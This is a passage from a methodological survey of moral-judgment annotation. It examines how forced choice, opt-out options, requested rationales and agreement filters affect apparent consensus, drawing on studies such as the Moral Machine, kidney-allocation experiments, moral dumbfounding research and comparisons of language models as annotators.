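Agreement can vary widely between questions even when the cases and the annotators stay the same. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators answer several questions about 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is also a close friend bullying students, and has to decide whether to report it. Staying silent is better for the friend, but most of the annotators chose to report the bullying.

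| Question | Agreement between pairs | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 |
| Is the description of that person good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Which option should be chosen, before reading the consequences? | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| Which option should be chosen, after reading the consequences? | 66–69% | 0.36 |

Agreement on the first question and on the two about the decision can be compared more directly than most agreement figures, because all three questions had two possible answers and the published figures imply chance agreement of about 50 percent for each. Neither the choice of cases nor the correction for chance can explain why kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.32. There were only three annotators, and another three would no doubt produce somewhat different numbers, but the choice of annotators alone is unlikely to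 explain a gap this large.

Shafiei and colleagues attribute the annotators' disagreement about what to do to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas. What is good for one person is clearer than what is right overall. The annotators evidently understood the dilemmas well enough to agree about who would benefit, so careless reading is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Missing information may have contributed, but telling annotators a negative consequence of each option hardly increased their agreement.

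Majority voting then hides the difference, because with three annotators and two options, every dilemma gets a majority label. The pairwise figures imply that all three annotators agreed on who would benefit in 94 of the 100 dilemmas, but on the decision in only about half. The other decision labels came from two-to-one votes, but look the same as unanimous ones in the finished dataset.

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, found a similar pattern in judgments of "cancelling", the public shaming of celebrities for their behaviour. They asked 57 activists, researchers and students to label 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities, and an average of 5.7 people labelled each comment. Annotators first said whether the writer meant to attack the celebrity, defend them or stay neutral. Then they rated the comment from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).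 Agreement (alpha) was 0.50 for the writer's stance and 0.22 for acceptability.

This comparison is less clean because one question had three categories and the other a four-point scale. Lo and colleagues still offer a plausible explanation, which is that people agree more about what a writer is trying to do than about whether it is acceptable. Hostility and unacceptability also did not always coincide in the comments. Most comments about J.K. Rowling defended her, but annotators found them relatively unacceptable on average because some attacked the actors who had criticised her.

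Some of the disagreement about acceptability may reflect the annotators' moral values. Lo and colleagues used a questionnaire to divide them into two groups, one of which cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups gave the comments an average rating of 2.03, but the group that cared more about those values was harsher on comments about Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and milder on comments about Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). These differences are small, and one group had only 16 members, but the overall averages don't show them at all.

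## Forced choice and the option not to choose

Suppose annotators have to say whether it is worse for Dana to read her partner's messages or for her partner to lie to her about an affair. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad has to pick one anyway, and so does someone who would first want to know whether Dana already suspected the affair. An opt-out, such as "equally bad" or "it depends", gives both of them another answer. But people choose opt-outs for different reasons, and researchers have to decide how to count those answers.

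### The Moral Machine's paired choices

Visitors to the Moral Machine faced 13 dilemmas. In each, they decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports that 2.3 million people made almost 40 million such choices.

The groups could differ in species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The dilemmas also varied whether the car had to swerve to save them. At least two of these nine factors varied in every dilemma, so a single choice doesn't reveal its reason. A visitor who saves two women and kills an old man may care about number, gender or age. The researchers separated the factors by averaging over many random combinations. For gender, the effect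 is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{man})$$

The effect was 0.12 for women over men, 0.16 for fit over unfit people, 0.35 for high over low status, 0.49 for young over old and 0.51 for more lives over fewer. In a dilemma between women and men where exactly one group survives, an effect of 0.12 means that visitors saved the women about 56 percent of the time and the men about 44 percent.

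An effect near zero is ambiguous. Visitors could produce it by ignoring gender, or by favouring women and men in equal numbers.

### Adding "treat equally"

Bigman and Gray asked about one factor at a time. They randomly assigned 1,129 people in the United States and Britain to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save, and 1,223 to a version that also let them answer "treat equally". In a later experiment, 843 Americans were given a reworded option, described below.

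| | Forced choice | Equal treatment, first wording | Equal treatment, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The majority for women under forced choice is much larger here than in the Moral Machine, probably because respondents could base their choice only on gender. Even a very slight preference for women is then enough to decide the answer, whereas in the Moral Machine other factors could outweigh it.

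Random assignment should make the first two groups alike, so their answers can be combined. When people had to choose, 96.1 percent saved children, and when they could choose equal treatment, 77.3 percent did, so at least 73 percent of people would do both. For gender, the overlap is at least 85 percent. These people can consistently want a car to ignore age and still prefer that the child survives if the car has to favour someone. The label "save the children" is fair as a description of that forced preference, but it misleads readers about whether these people want the car to consider age.

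Dropping the equal-treatment answers would hide this. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents still took a side on age, and 98 percent of them saved the children, which is close to the forced-choice result.

The answers about numbers suggest that "treat equally" confused some people. Four in ten chose it over saving more lives, although valuing every life equally is a common reason to save more of them. Others may have assumed that nobody would die, since only the other two options mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the option in their second experiment to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 percent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

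In a third experiment, 993 people chose between two cars. One car's decisions were based only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other's were also based on age, gender and status. Nine in ten people chose the first car. This was also a forced choice, and neither option matched the preference of someone who wanted to protect children but ignore status.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's makers

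Awad and colleagues point out that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since the options in every dilemma also differed in some other way. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect. This is a good argument that visitors cared about age when choosing, but it doesn't show that they wanted cars to follow the same rule.

Their objection to the missing word "kill" is stronger. On half of the questions, the reworded option was 16 to 27 percentage points less popular than the original. Some of that drop may have another cause, because the original wording went to quasi-representative panels in two countries and the new wording went to American crowd workers three months later. A split ballot would have avoided this problem. Even if the wording explains the whole drop, a majority still chose equal treatment on age, and a very large majority did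 on gender.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page of nine sliders, one for each factor, which visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors could put it in the middle to treat both equally. More than 99 percent of those who saw the page, or 585,531 people, moved at least one slider. The final slider positions confirmed four strong preferences from the dilemmas: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over those who weren't. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences. The one clear conflict was over social status. Visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but mostly treated both groups equally on the slider.

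The sliders are a poor test of the preference for the young because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices in the dilemmas, rather than in the middle. A visitor who had just chosen to save several children found the age slider already set toward saving the young, and had to contradict those choices to move it to the midpoint. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were reluctant to do so.

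Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it, between 190,862 and 581,496 depending on the slider. This excludes visitors who never touched the slider, about two thirds of visitors for the least-used one. The starting position can still affect the remaining answers, because a visitor can drag the slider part of the way to the middle and stop. The restriction also excludes anyone whose slider started at the midpoint and who was happy to leave it there. A better test would start the sliders at random positions, or show them to people who hadn't done the dilemmas.

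The result for social status is more convincing because visitors moved away from their earlier choices on that feature. Both sets of data suggest that people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, so the two sides agree about most personal features and still disagree mainly about age.

### What treating people equally requires

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose equal treatment mostly want impartiality, meaning that personal features such as age should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons but doesn't determine whom the car hits, so the car needs a further rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim.

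In the study, 102 people considered three dilemmas, which required choosing between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant answered every dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the additional option. The alternation version, for example, stated explicitly that the car would sometimes kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person. This wording largely answers the objection that equal treatment sounds harmless.

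| | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
| Gender | 89.5% |
| Social status | 73.5% |
| Age | 41.2% |
| Staying on course | 76.1% |
| Choosing at random | 67.0% |
| Alternating | 61.1% |

The first three rows average over the rules, and the last three over the dilemmas. Large majorities again wanted cars to ignore gender and status, but 59 percent wanted them to save the child.

The more popular answer to the age question depends on which of its four versions people see. More people favour saving the child when they have to choose and when the alternative is a concrete impartial rule. More favour equal treatment when the option is "treat equally" or when the car ignores personal features. On gender, only the forced choice produces a majority for saving women. The 88 percent agreement on saving women is therefore an example of manufactured consensus if a developer takes it to mean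 that cars should favour women.

The age figures come from different samples, and the newest is small, with a margin of error of up to about ten points. Participants also saw all nine versions and a note saying that the options were similar but not identical, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the rules. Some participants who chose to stay on course may object to swerving into someone, whether or not they care about impartiality.

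Two other experiments that Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman describe are consistent with the results for gender and status. De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found less moral outrage at cars that kill at random than at cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) found that people preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical cases and when their decisions had real stakes. In the newer experiment, staying on course was more popular than random choice, so random choice may appeal to people mainly because it is impartial.

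### Counting the coin flips

If a label has to be one of two answers, researchers need a rule for the opt-outs. They can drop them, which assumes that people who opt out would have voted like everyone else, or split them evenly between the two answers, which assumes that these people have no preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested both rules on a question about kidney transplants.

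Participants saw 15 pairs of patients and decided who should get the only available kidney. They knew each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, and another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". In every pair, both groups favored the same patient over the other. Across all pairs, the favored patient received 751 votes and the other patient 149 when people had to choose. When the coin was available, the favored patient received 581 votes, the other patient 74 and the coin 275.

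| | Share for the majority patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin votes counted as a separate answer | 62% |
| Coin votes dropped | 89% |
| Coin votes split evenly | 77% |

Dropping the coin votes overstates the forced majority because the coin took proportionally more votes from the less popular patient. That patient's share fell by about half, from 17 to 8 percent, while the majority patient's share fell by a quarter.

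Splitting the coin votes understates the majority because people who flip a coin often lean one way. If the two groups were alike and the coin changed nobody else's vote, the share $x$ of coin votes that would have gone to the majority patient under forced choice follows from

$$\frac{581 + 275x}{930} = \frac{751}{900}$$

This gives $x \approx 0.71$. The coin flippers were closer to an even split than the people who chose a patient (89 percent), but they weren't indifferent. A researcher can work out $x$ only by also running the forced version, so no fixed rule will recover the forced result in another dataset.

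McElfresh and colleagues reject both rules at the 1 percent level. Their tests treat each person's 15 votes as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

Letting people flip a coin changed the size of the majorities much more than their direction. In 13 of the 15 pairs, the patient most people chose under forced choice still got more votes than either the other patient or the coin. In one pair, 54 of 60 people (90 percent) chose the same patient when they had to pick one, but only 22 of 62 (35 percent) did when they could flip a coin, and 35 flipped it. The researchers illustrate this kind of shift with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin. Forced choice therefore makes a difference of one drink a week look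 like a widely accepted reason to save one person over another.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets language models answer "equal" or "depends" to moral dilemmas, drops those answers before ranking the models' values, and reports separately how often they occurred. Without that rate, readers cannot tell whether a ranking is based on most of the answers or only a few.

Researchers could also ask everyone who opts out which way they lean. Together, the two sets of answers would show how many people want to take a side and which side the others would take if they had to. The follow-up might lead some people to invent a preference, so it would be best to keep those answers separate from the first ones.

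### When people flip the coin

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to predict when a person would flip the coin. They assume that each patient has an overall value to the person deciding, $u$, calculated from age, drinking and dependents. The person flips the coin when the values meet a condition involving a personal threshold, $\lambda$, with some random noise. They fitted five such models to 106 people who had each judged 40 pairs and used the coin at least once:

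| Model | The person flips the coin when | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | $\lvert u(A) - u(B) \rvert < \lambda$ | 29 people |
| Large difference | $\lvert u(A) - u(B) \rvert > \lambda$ | 11 people |
| Low desirability | $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are both below $\lambda$ | 8 people |
| High desirability | $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are both above $\lambda$ | 22 people |
| Conflict | neither patient is better on every feature by at least $\lambda$ | 0 people |

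Standard models and a small neural network fitted the other 36 people best. If people flipped a coin only when the patients were nearly equal, the small-difference model should have fitted almost everyone best. It did best of the five but fitted only about a quarter of the group. The results for the high-desirability model suggest that others flipped the coin when both patients seemed to deserve the kidney. Each model was fitted to 20 answers per person, so some people were probably matched to the wrong one.

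The conflict model's failure doesn't show that inner conflict is rare. The model defines conflict strictly, and the small-difference model can capture conflict too. Suppose one patient is much younger and the other has two children. If age and children matter equally to someone, the two patients' overall values are nearly the same, as they would be if the patients were identical.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate these situations by adding up the reasons on each side:

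$$s^{+} = \sum_j \omega_j \,[u_j(A) - u_j(B)]_+ \qquad s^{-} = \sum_j \omega_j \,[u_j(B) - u_j(A)]_+$$

Here $u_j$ is how well an option does on priority $j$, such as saving the young, and $\omega_j$ is the weight of that priority. The brackets keep positive differences and turn negative ones into zero. The person is indifferent if both sums are close to zero, and in conflict if both are large and similar. Sums of 0.1 and 0 have the same difference as sums of 3.1 and 3, but only the second pair describes a hard choice.

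Some evidence suggests that hard choices are common. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in interviews with 20 people who had each answered three comparisons. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, and eight did so at least twice. But many of those who hesitated might still have settled on an answer if they had been offered a coin flip as a way to opt out.

They also simulated people in this position who had to choose. These people either picked at random, followed their single most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. A program then tried to learn their priorities, treating every answer as a sincere choice. Its decisions lost 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the available value on typical new cases, but 17 to 39 percent on the worst case. If real people behave similarly, a model trained on forced choices could look accurate on average and still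 go badly wrong on a few cases. Combining many people's answers wouldn't necessarily help. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, warn that group preferences can't represent a population if the models of its individual members are inaccurate.

### What an opt-out can mean

A person who flips the coin may have one of at least five reasons. The right-hand column gives a change to the task that should make such a person answer differently:

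| Reason | What the person might think | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal claims | "They deserve it equally." | Give one patient a slightly stronger claim |
| Missing information | "How long has each been waiting?" | Supply the missing fact |
| Inner conflict | "One is younger, but the other has children." | Remove one of the competing reasons |
| Refusal to decide | "I shouldn't choose who lives." | Let a doctor or a committee make the decision |
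| Low effort | "The coin is quickest." | Make the coin take longer than an ordinary answer |

The label should reflect why an annotator didn't choose. An annotator who thinks the patients have equal claims has reached a verdict about the case, and a dataset should record it as one. Someone who lacks information hasn't reached a verdict on the case as written, and might agree with everyone else if it gave more detail. Someone who refuses to decide may still have a clear view of which patient has the stronger claim. McElfresh and colleagues cite research on people who do not want to "play god", and suggest that some of their own participants used the coin to avoid a difficult decision or responsibility for it.

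A single opt-out button records the same answer for all these people. If half of the annotators in Dana's case choose "it depends", some may mean that the act is excusable in certain circumstances, and others that the description is too short. The opt-out can therefore also manufacture consensus, because annotators who choose it may not share a verdict on the act. Separate buttons for "equally bad" and "not enough information" would help if annotators can tell why they are hesitating.

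Annotators may also reject both answers because they can think of something better to do. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five people judge each of 307 dilemmas with four options: the original two, a compromise between them, and an alternative that reframed the problem. One of the two added options won in about 61 percent of the dilemmas, compared with the 50 percent expected if people answered at random. The compromise won in 35 to 38 percent, clearly more than the 25 percent expected by chance, while the reframed option did no better than chance.

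A compromise differs from an ordinary opt-out because it changes what the people in the story can do. If Dana can ask her partner about the affair, reading the messages looks worse than it did when her only other choice was to stay ignorant. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Di Nucci (2013) in which people became much less willing to divert a trolley onto a bystander once they could imagine sacrificing themselves instead. A new option can therefore lower support for an old one by changing how people judge it, even among those who don't choose the new option. Such a change isn't evidence that the original label was wrong for the two-option case.

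### Saving effort

Survey researchers disagreed for a long time about whether "no opinion" options filter out people who would otherwise make up an answer or attract people who have an opinion but don't want to work it out. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys, and the results favoured the second view. People were most likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education or put little effort into the survey, and on questions that came late in it. Leaving the option out didn't make the answers less reliable.

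This is a serious concern for annotation, where people judge hundreds of cases for pay. But removing the opt-out doesn't make tired annotators careful. They may just answer "wrong" where they would have answered "no opinion", and that carelessness is harder to spot.

Low effort can explain only part of the popularity of substantive options such as "treat equally" and "flip a coin". Someone who always clicks the easiest button adds to the opt-out count on every question, so the lowest count is an upper limit on how many people do this. In the kidney experiment, between 7 and 35 of the 62 participants flipped the coin, depending on the question, so at most seven flipped it every time. Likewise, at most 18 percent of the people who saw the reworded equality option can have chosen it on every question, yet 93 percent chose it for gender. Some people may still have used the option selectively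 to avoid thinking about hard cases, and counting opt-outs can't rule that out. Response times might help, since an annotator who is avoiding effort should answer faster than one who is torn.

### Language models and the coin

Developers who use language models as annotators can't rely on an opt-out to reveal hard cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of patients from the experiment by McElfresh and colleagues and compared the models' answers with those of the human participants. When a choice was required, 17 percent of the human answers favored the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the answers from eight of the models. Sixty runs of one model aren't comparable to sixty people with different values, but a developer who collected labels this way would see a much stronger consensus than the human answers show.

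When Dickerson and colleagues added a "flip a coin" option, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with four more explicit options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording made some difference for a few models, but none of the options became common. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may behave differently.

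Training four smaller open models on 3,960 human decisions, including coin flips, made them opt out more often, but mostly on pairs where the human participant had not. None of the four had used the coin before training, and all of them did afterwards. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came on pairs where the participant had picked a patient, and they did not flip the coin on more than 75 percent of the pairs where the participant had flipped it. If people flip the coin about 30 percent of the time, as they did in the first kidney experiment, a model that flipped it at random would be wrong on about 70 percent of its flips. The trained models may therefore have learned how often people opt out but little about which pairs lead them to do so.

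Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because only one person had judged each test pair and another person might have answered differently. A small neural network trained only on the same kidney decisions predicted 67 percent of the answers correctly, about the same as the best of the four language models at 66 percent. To test whether a model can identify hard cases, researchers would need many people's answers to each pair, so that they could compare the model's coin flips with the share of people who chose to flip a coin.

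## Asking annotators for reasons

When annotators choose "it depends", the dataset records that they hesitated but not why. A label of "wrong" is hardly more informative, since it could be a considered verdict or a quick guess. Researchers can ask annotators for a reason, often called a rationale, but asking for one may change the verdict.

### Three ways to ask

Annotators can write a reason before or after they give a verdict. In Dana's case, someone might write "couples need some privacy" and then choose "wrong", or choose "wrong" first and then explain it. In a third design, researchers show one annotator's reason to others, who may then revise their verdicts.

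A request for reasons could change verdicts in four ways:

| What annotators do | Most likely when | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Take more care | They have to give any reason at all | Raises it, if they had been making careless mistakes |
| Choose a verdict that is easy to defend | Reasons come before the verdict | Raises it if they think of the same rule, lowers it if they think of different ones |
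| Discount a feeling they can't put into words | Reasons come before the verdict | Lowers it, if most of them shared the feeling |
| Persuade one another | They see each other's reasons | Raises it |

For example, an annotator who finds Dana's snooping creepy but can't say what harm it did might settle for "not wrong".

Annotators who have had to explain one verdict expect to explain the next, so after the first case it may matter little whether researchers ask for reasons before or after each verdict. Researchers could avoid creating this expectation by collecting all the verdicts before they mention reasons, but annotators might then have forgotten why they answered as they did. In the rule-violation experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, the order of verdict and justification made little difference.

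### Web pages and strawberry jam

The clearest evidence that asking for reasons raises agreement comes from a study of search relevance, not morality. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to rate how relevant 700 web pages were to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In the standard task, workers only chose a rating. In the rationale task, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the two-stage task, four reviewers saw one worker's rating and excerpt, and either confirmed the rating or changed it. The researchers collected five ratings per page in each version and compared them with the ratings of trained assessors.

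| | Standard | Rationale | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa (relevant or not) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% | 85% (with one reviewer) |
| Accuracy of five merged ratings | 86% | 92% | 96% |

The figures for the rationale task exclude the excerpts, so the request alone seems to have improved the ratings. Workers probably took more care because they had to search the page for a quotation. Experienced workers spent only slightly longer on each page (about 29 seconds instead of 27). The extra step may also have discouraged careless workers, since people on these platforms choose their own tasks.

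The reviewers in the two-stage task had all seen the same first rating, so they might have agreed because they deferred to it. The comparison with trained assessors makes this unlikely, since reviewers corrected 82 percent of the first workers' mistakes and introduced none. The 82 percent figure seems to describe the merged ratings, though, because a single reviewer only raised accuracy to 85 percent. Moral annotation has no answer key like the assessors' ratings, so researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers had corrected a mistake or just followed the first annotator.

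Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that analysing reasons can also make judgments worse. They had 49 students rate strawberry jams, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses, and analysing reasons again led to choices further from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on whatever criteria come to mind, which may not be the ones that matter most.

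Annotators can usually find support for a relevance rating in the text, whereas people may struggle to say why they like a jam. Moral annotation includes both kinds of case. An annotator can point to the lie in a story about lying, but may find it harder to explain what is wrong with a disgusting meal that harms nobody.

The jam experiment measured how closely students agreed with experts, not with one another. If every student had focused on sweetness, their ratings could have become more alike while moving further from the experts' ratings. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed, although they argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons. It is hard to say which kind of moral verdict is better, so asking annotators for reasons and not asking can both be defensible.

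### Moral verdicts made with reasons in mind

No experiment seems to have randomly asked some people in a moral labelling task for reasons and others only for labels. The closest evidence comes from psychology. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) randomly told some participants to go with their gut reactions, and others to think about reasons that would justify their answers and to expect to explain their reasoning at the end. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether the action was acceptable in each of 48 dilemmas. The action would break a moral rule by causing harm in half the dilemmas, and follow one by preventing harm in the other half.

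In all three experiments (with 165, 249 and 503 people), participants' answers followed the moral rules more closely when they thought about reasons. On an index from 0 to 1, sensitivity to the rules rose from 0.40 to 0.49, from 0.56 to 0.62, and from 0.61 to 0.67. Another group in the third experiment, who took a moment to think about their gut reactions, scored 0.59, so pausing to think did not produce the effect on its own.

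People may have chosen answers they could easily defend with a reason like "you shouldn't kill." They may also have remembered a rule they sincerely accept. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the same participants both thought about reasons and expected to explain themselves.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect on agreement. These are the shares who found the action acceptable in the third experiment:

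| | Gut reaction | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Causes harm, benefits outweigh costs | 39% | 35% |
| Causes harm, costs outweigh benefits | 13% | 10% |
| Prevents harm, benefits outweigh costs | 84% | 86% |
| Prevents harm, costs outweigh benefits | 57% | 59% |

All four shares moved slightly further from an even split, as did 11 of the 12 shares across the three experiments. If every dilemma in a row had the same split, two random participants would agree about 64 percent of the time when they followed their gut and 66 percent when they thought about reasons. The majority stayed on the same side in every row of every experiment, though it may have changed for individual dilemmas. For the first row, which includes dilemmas like the trolley problem, the difference between the gut and reasons groups was not statistically significant in any experiment.

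Reasons that people consider after deciding seem to matter less. Ng and colleagues describe experiments by Stanley and colleagues in which participants resolved a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for or against their choice. Few changed their minds. But the researchers supplied these reasons, and writing one's own might have a different effect.

### Verdicts that people can't defend

Psychologists use the term moral dumbfounding for when people stick to a moral verdict they can't give a reason for. For almost two decades, the evidence came from a single unpublished study of 30 people. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for moral dumbfounding outside the West. In one of their scenarios, a research assistant takes home and eats meat from a body that a laboratory was about to discard.

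Participants rated the act, read three counterarguments, and then chose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with it, it's wrong but I can't think of a reason, or it's wrong and I can give a valid reason. About half of 42 Chinese students and half of 181 Indian participants admitted to having no reason in at least one of four scenarios. Average ratings in these groups barely changed after the counterarguments. The problem also extended beyond taboos, as 26 percent of the Indian participants had no reason for condemning the sacrifice of one person to stop a trolley, compared with 24 percent for the cannibalism.

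A protocol that requires reasons has to do something with these verdicts. Another 123 Chinese students judged only the cannibalism scenario. Of these, 57 called it wrong and said they had a reason, 47 called it wrong without one, and 19 saw nothing wrong. The label depends on what happens to the 47:

| | Wrong | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers keep every verdict | 104 (85%) | 19 (15%) |
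| Researchers drop verdicts without a reason | 57 (75%) | 19 (25%) |
| Everyone without a reason switches sides | 57 (46%) | 66 (54%) |

The last row is an extreme case. The share of people who rated the act as wrong fell only from 68 to 65 percent during the task, so it is likely that few people would change their rating and that more would make up a reason.

Even the 104 verdicts in the first row partly depend on the answer options. When the students rated the act again on a seven-point scale, only 80 placed it on the "wrong" side, and 28 chose the midpoint. At least 24 students therefore called the act wrong on the earlier question, which had no neutral answer, but not on the scale.

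Researchers disagree about how common dumbfounding is. McHugh and colleagues describe an experiment by Royzman and colleagues, in which people readily endorsed possible reasons, such as the risk of harm, when the researchers offered them. Once the researchers excluded these people, dumbfounding effectively disappeared. McHugh and colleagues reply that the method wrongly excluded too many people, and that endorsing a reason from a list doesn't show that it led to the verdict. With McHugh and colleagues' own measure, anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page, so some people may have denied having one to save effort.

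### Showing reasons to other annotators

Annotators who see each other's reasons usually also see each other's verdicts, and the verdicts alone can change their minds. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from Reddit twice. Between the two judgments, some participants saw what share of Reddit users had disagreed with them, but not the users' arguments. These participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group. The effect was stronger when more users had disagreed, so this feedback probably pulls people towards the majority. To measure what reasons add, an experiment would need a group that sees only the verdicts.

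Discussion can also produce agreement on moral questions. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019), 3,870 people across two experiments judged whether controversial actions were acceptable and then discussed them in groups of three. A mediation procedure helped groups reach consensus, and successful groups often included someone who was highly confident in a moderate view. Agreement therefore depended partly on who was in the group and how the discussion was run, so dataset builders who use discussion would have to decide both.

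In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used discussion to write guidelines for rating the toxicity of online comments, a task close to moral judgment. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 percent on the most disputed tenth of comments. The reduction was 22.2 percent for rating the similarity of two words, a task with no moral content. Some of these reductions could be due to chance, because cases picked for unusually high disagreement tend to show less of it when new people judge them.

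Outside moral annotation, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that discussion made text classification more accurate, but whether discussion settled a disagreement depended partly on its cause. Reasons can also come from an AI model. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looking for sponsored social media posts agreed more when they saw model-written explanations, though higher agreement alone can't show that those explanations were right.

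Agreement reached through discussion may not last. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. According to *Deliberation in group decisions*, which appears to report the same experiment, groups tended to settle on unanimous decisions even when the rules didn't require it. Discussion made choices more moderate, but the effect disappeared when people decided alone again. Dividing money differs from giving a moral verdict, but researchers could check moral labels the same way by asking annotators for another private verdict some time after the discussion.

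### When language models explain themselves

Asking language models to explain their answers can raise agreement without improving the answers. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) asked five models to identify German texts that use moral values to support a demand, such as a call to stop eating meat because animals suffer. The models had to recognise moral arguments, not give moral verdicts. The researchers used three pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differed only in whether the models had to spell out their reasoning.

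The models agreed more with each other when they gave reasons, but their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, rose in seven of the 15 comparisons and fell in eight. The models also shared a tendency to find moralizing where people did not. In a sample of 150 texts, they labeled 59 percent as moralizing, while the human experts averaged 38 percent. Asking for reasons can also affect models' bias towards yes or no, which a later section covers.

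### Different grounds for the same label

Asking for reasons can be useful even if it changes no verdicts. Suppose Dana's partner is a man, and five annotators all say she was wrong to read his messages. Three write that everyone has a right to privacy in a relationship. The other two write that a man may check his girlfriend's phone, but she may not check his. The label is unanimous, but the two groups hold incompatible views, and they would split three to two if he had read her messages instead.

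*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) contains a milder example of this among its judgments of harm in AI-generated images. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, annotators cited sexual content 19 times, stereotyping 18 times and violence once, and in four answers they said it wasn't harmful. Sexual content and stereotyping are compatible objections, but a developer who saw only the label "harmful" wouldn't know which one to address.

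Wang and colleagues also let annotators write comments. A third of the 637 annotators never did, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, together at least a third of all comments. Optional reasons can therefore overrepresent a minority who comment often. Requiring a reason from everyone would avoid that, but it would also push people without a reason to invent one. Swapping the roles in Dana's case is a better test, because it shows whether annotators apply the principle they wrote down.

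## Agreement filters and merged labels in moral datasets

After annotators answer, researchers decide which cases to keep and how to turn the answers into labels. These decisions can make a dataset look more unanimous than its annotators were, without changing any individual answer. ETHICS is a good case to study because Hendrycks and colleagues describe their filters in detail.

### How ETHICS defines and selects its cases

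The part of ETHICS on everyday morality contains about 10,000 short cases and 11,000 long ones. Crowd workers wrote the short cases, which are one or two sentences long. Each worker had to write one scenario where the narrator does something clearly wrong and another where the narrator does something "not clearly wrong".

The second class mixes good acts such as returning a lost wallet, neutral acts such as eating an apple, and acts that people have doubts about. Five annotators can agree that an act is "not clearly wrong" even if one admires it and the other four are unsure.

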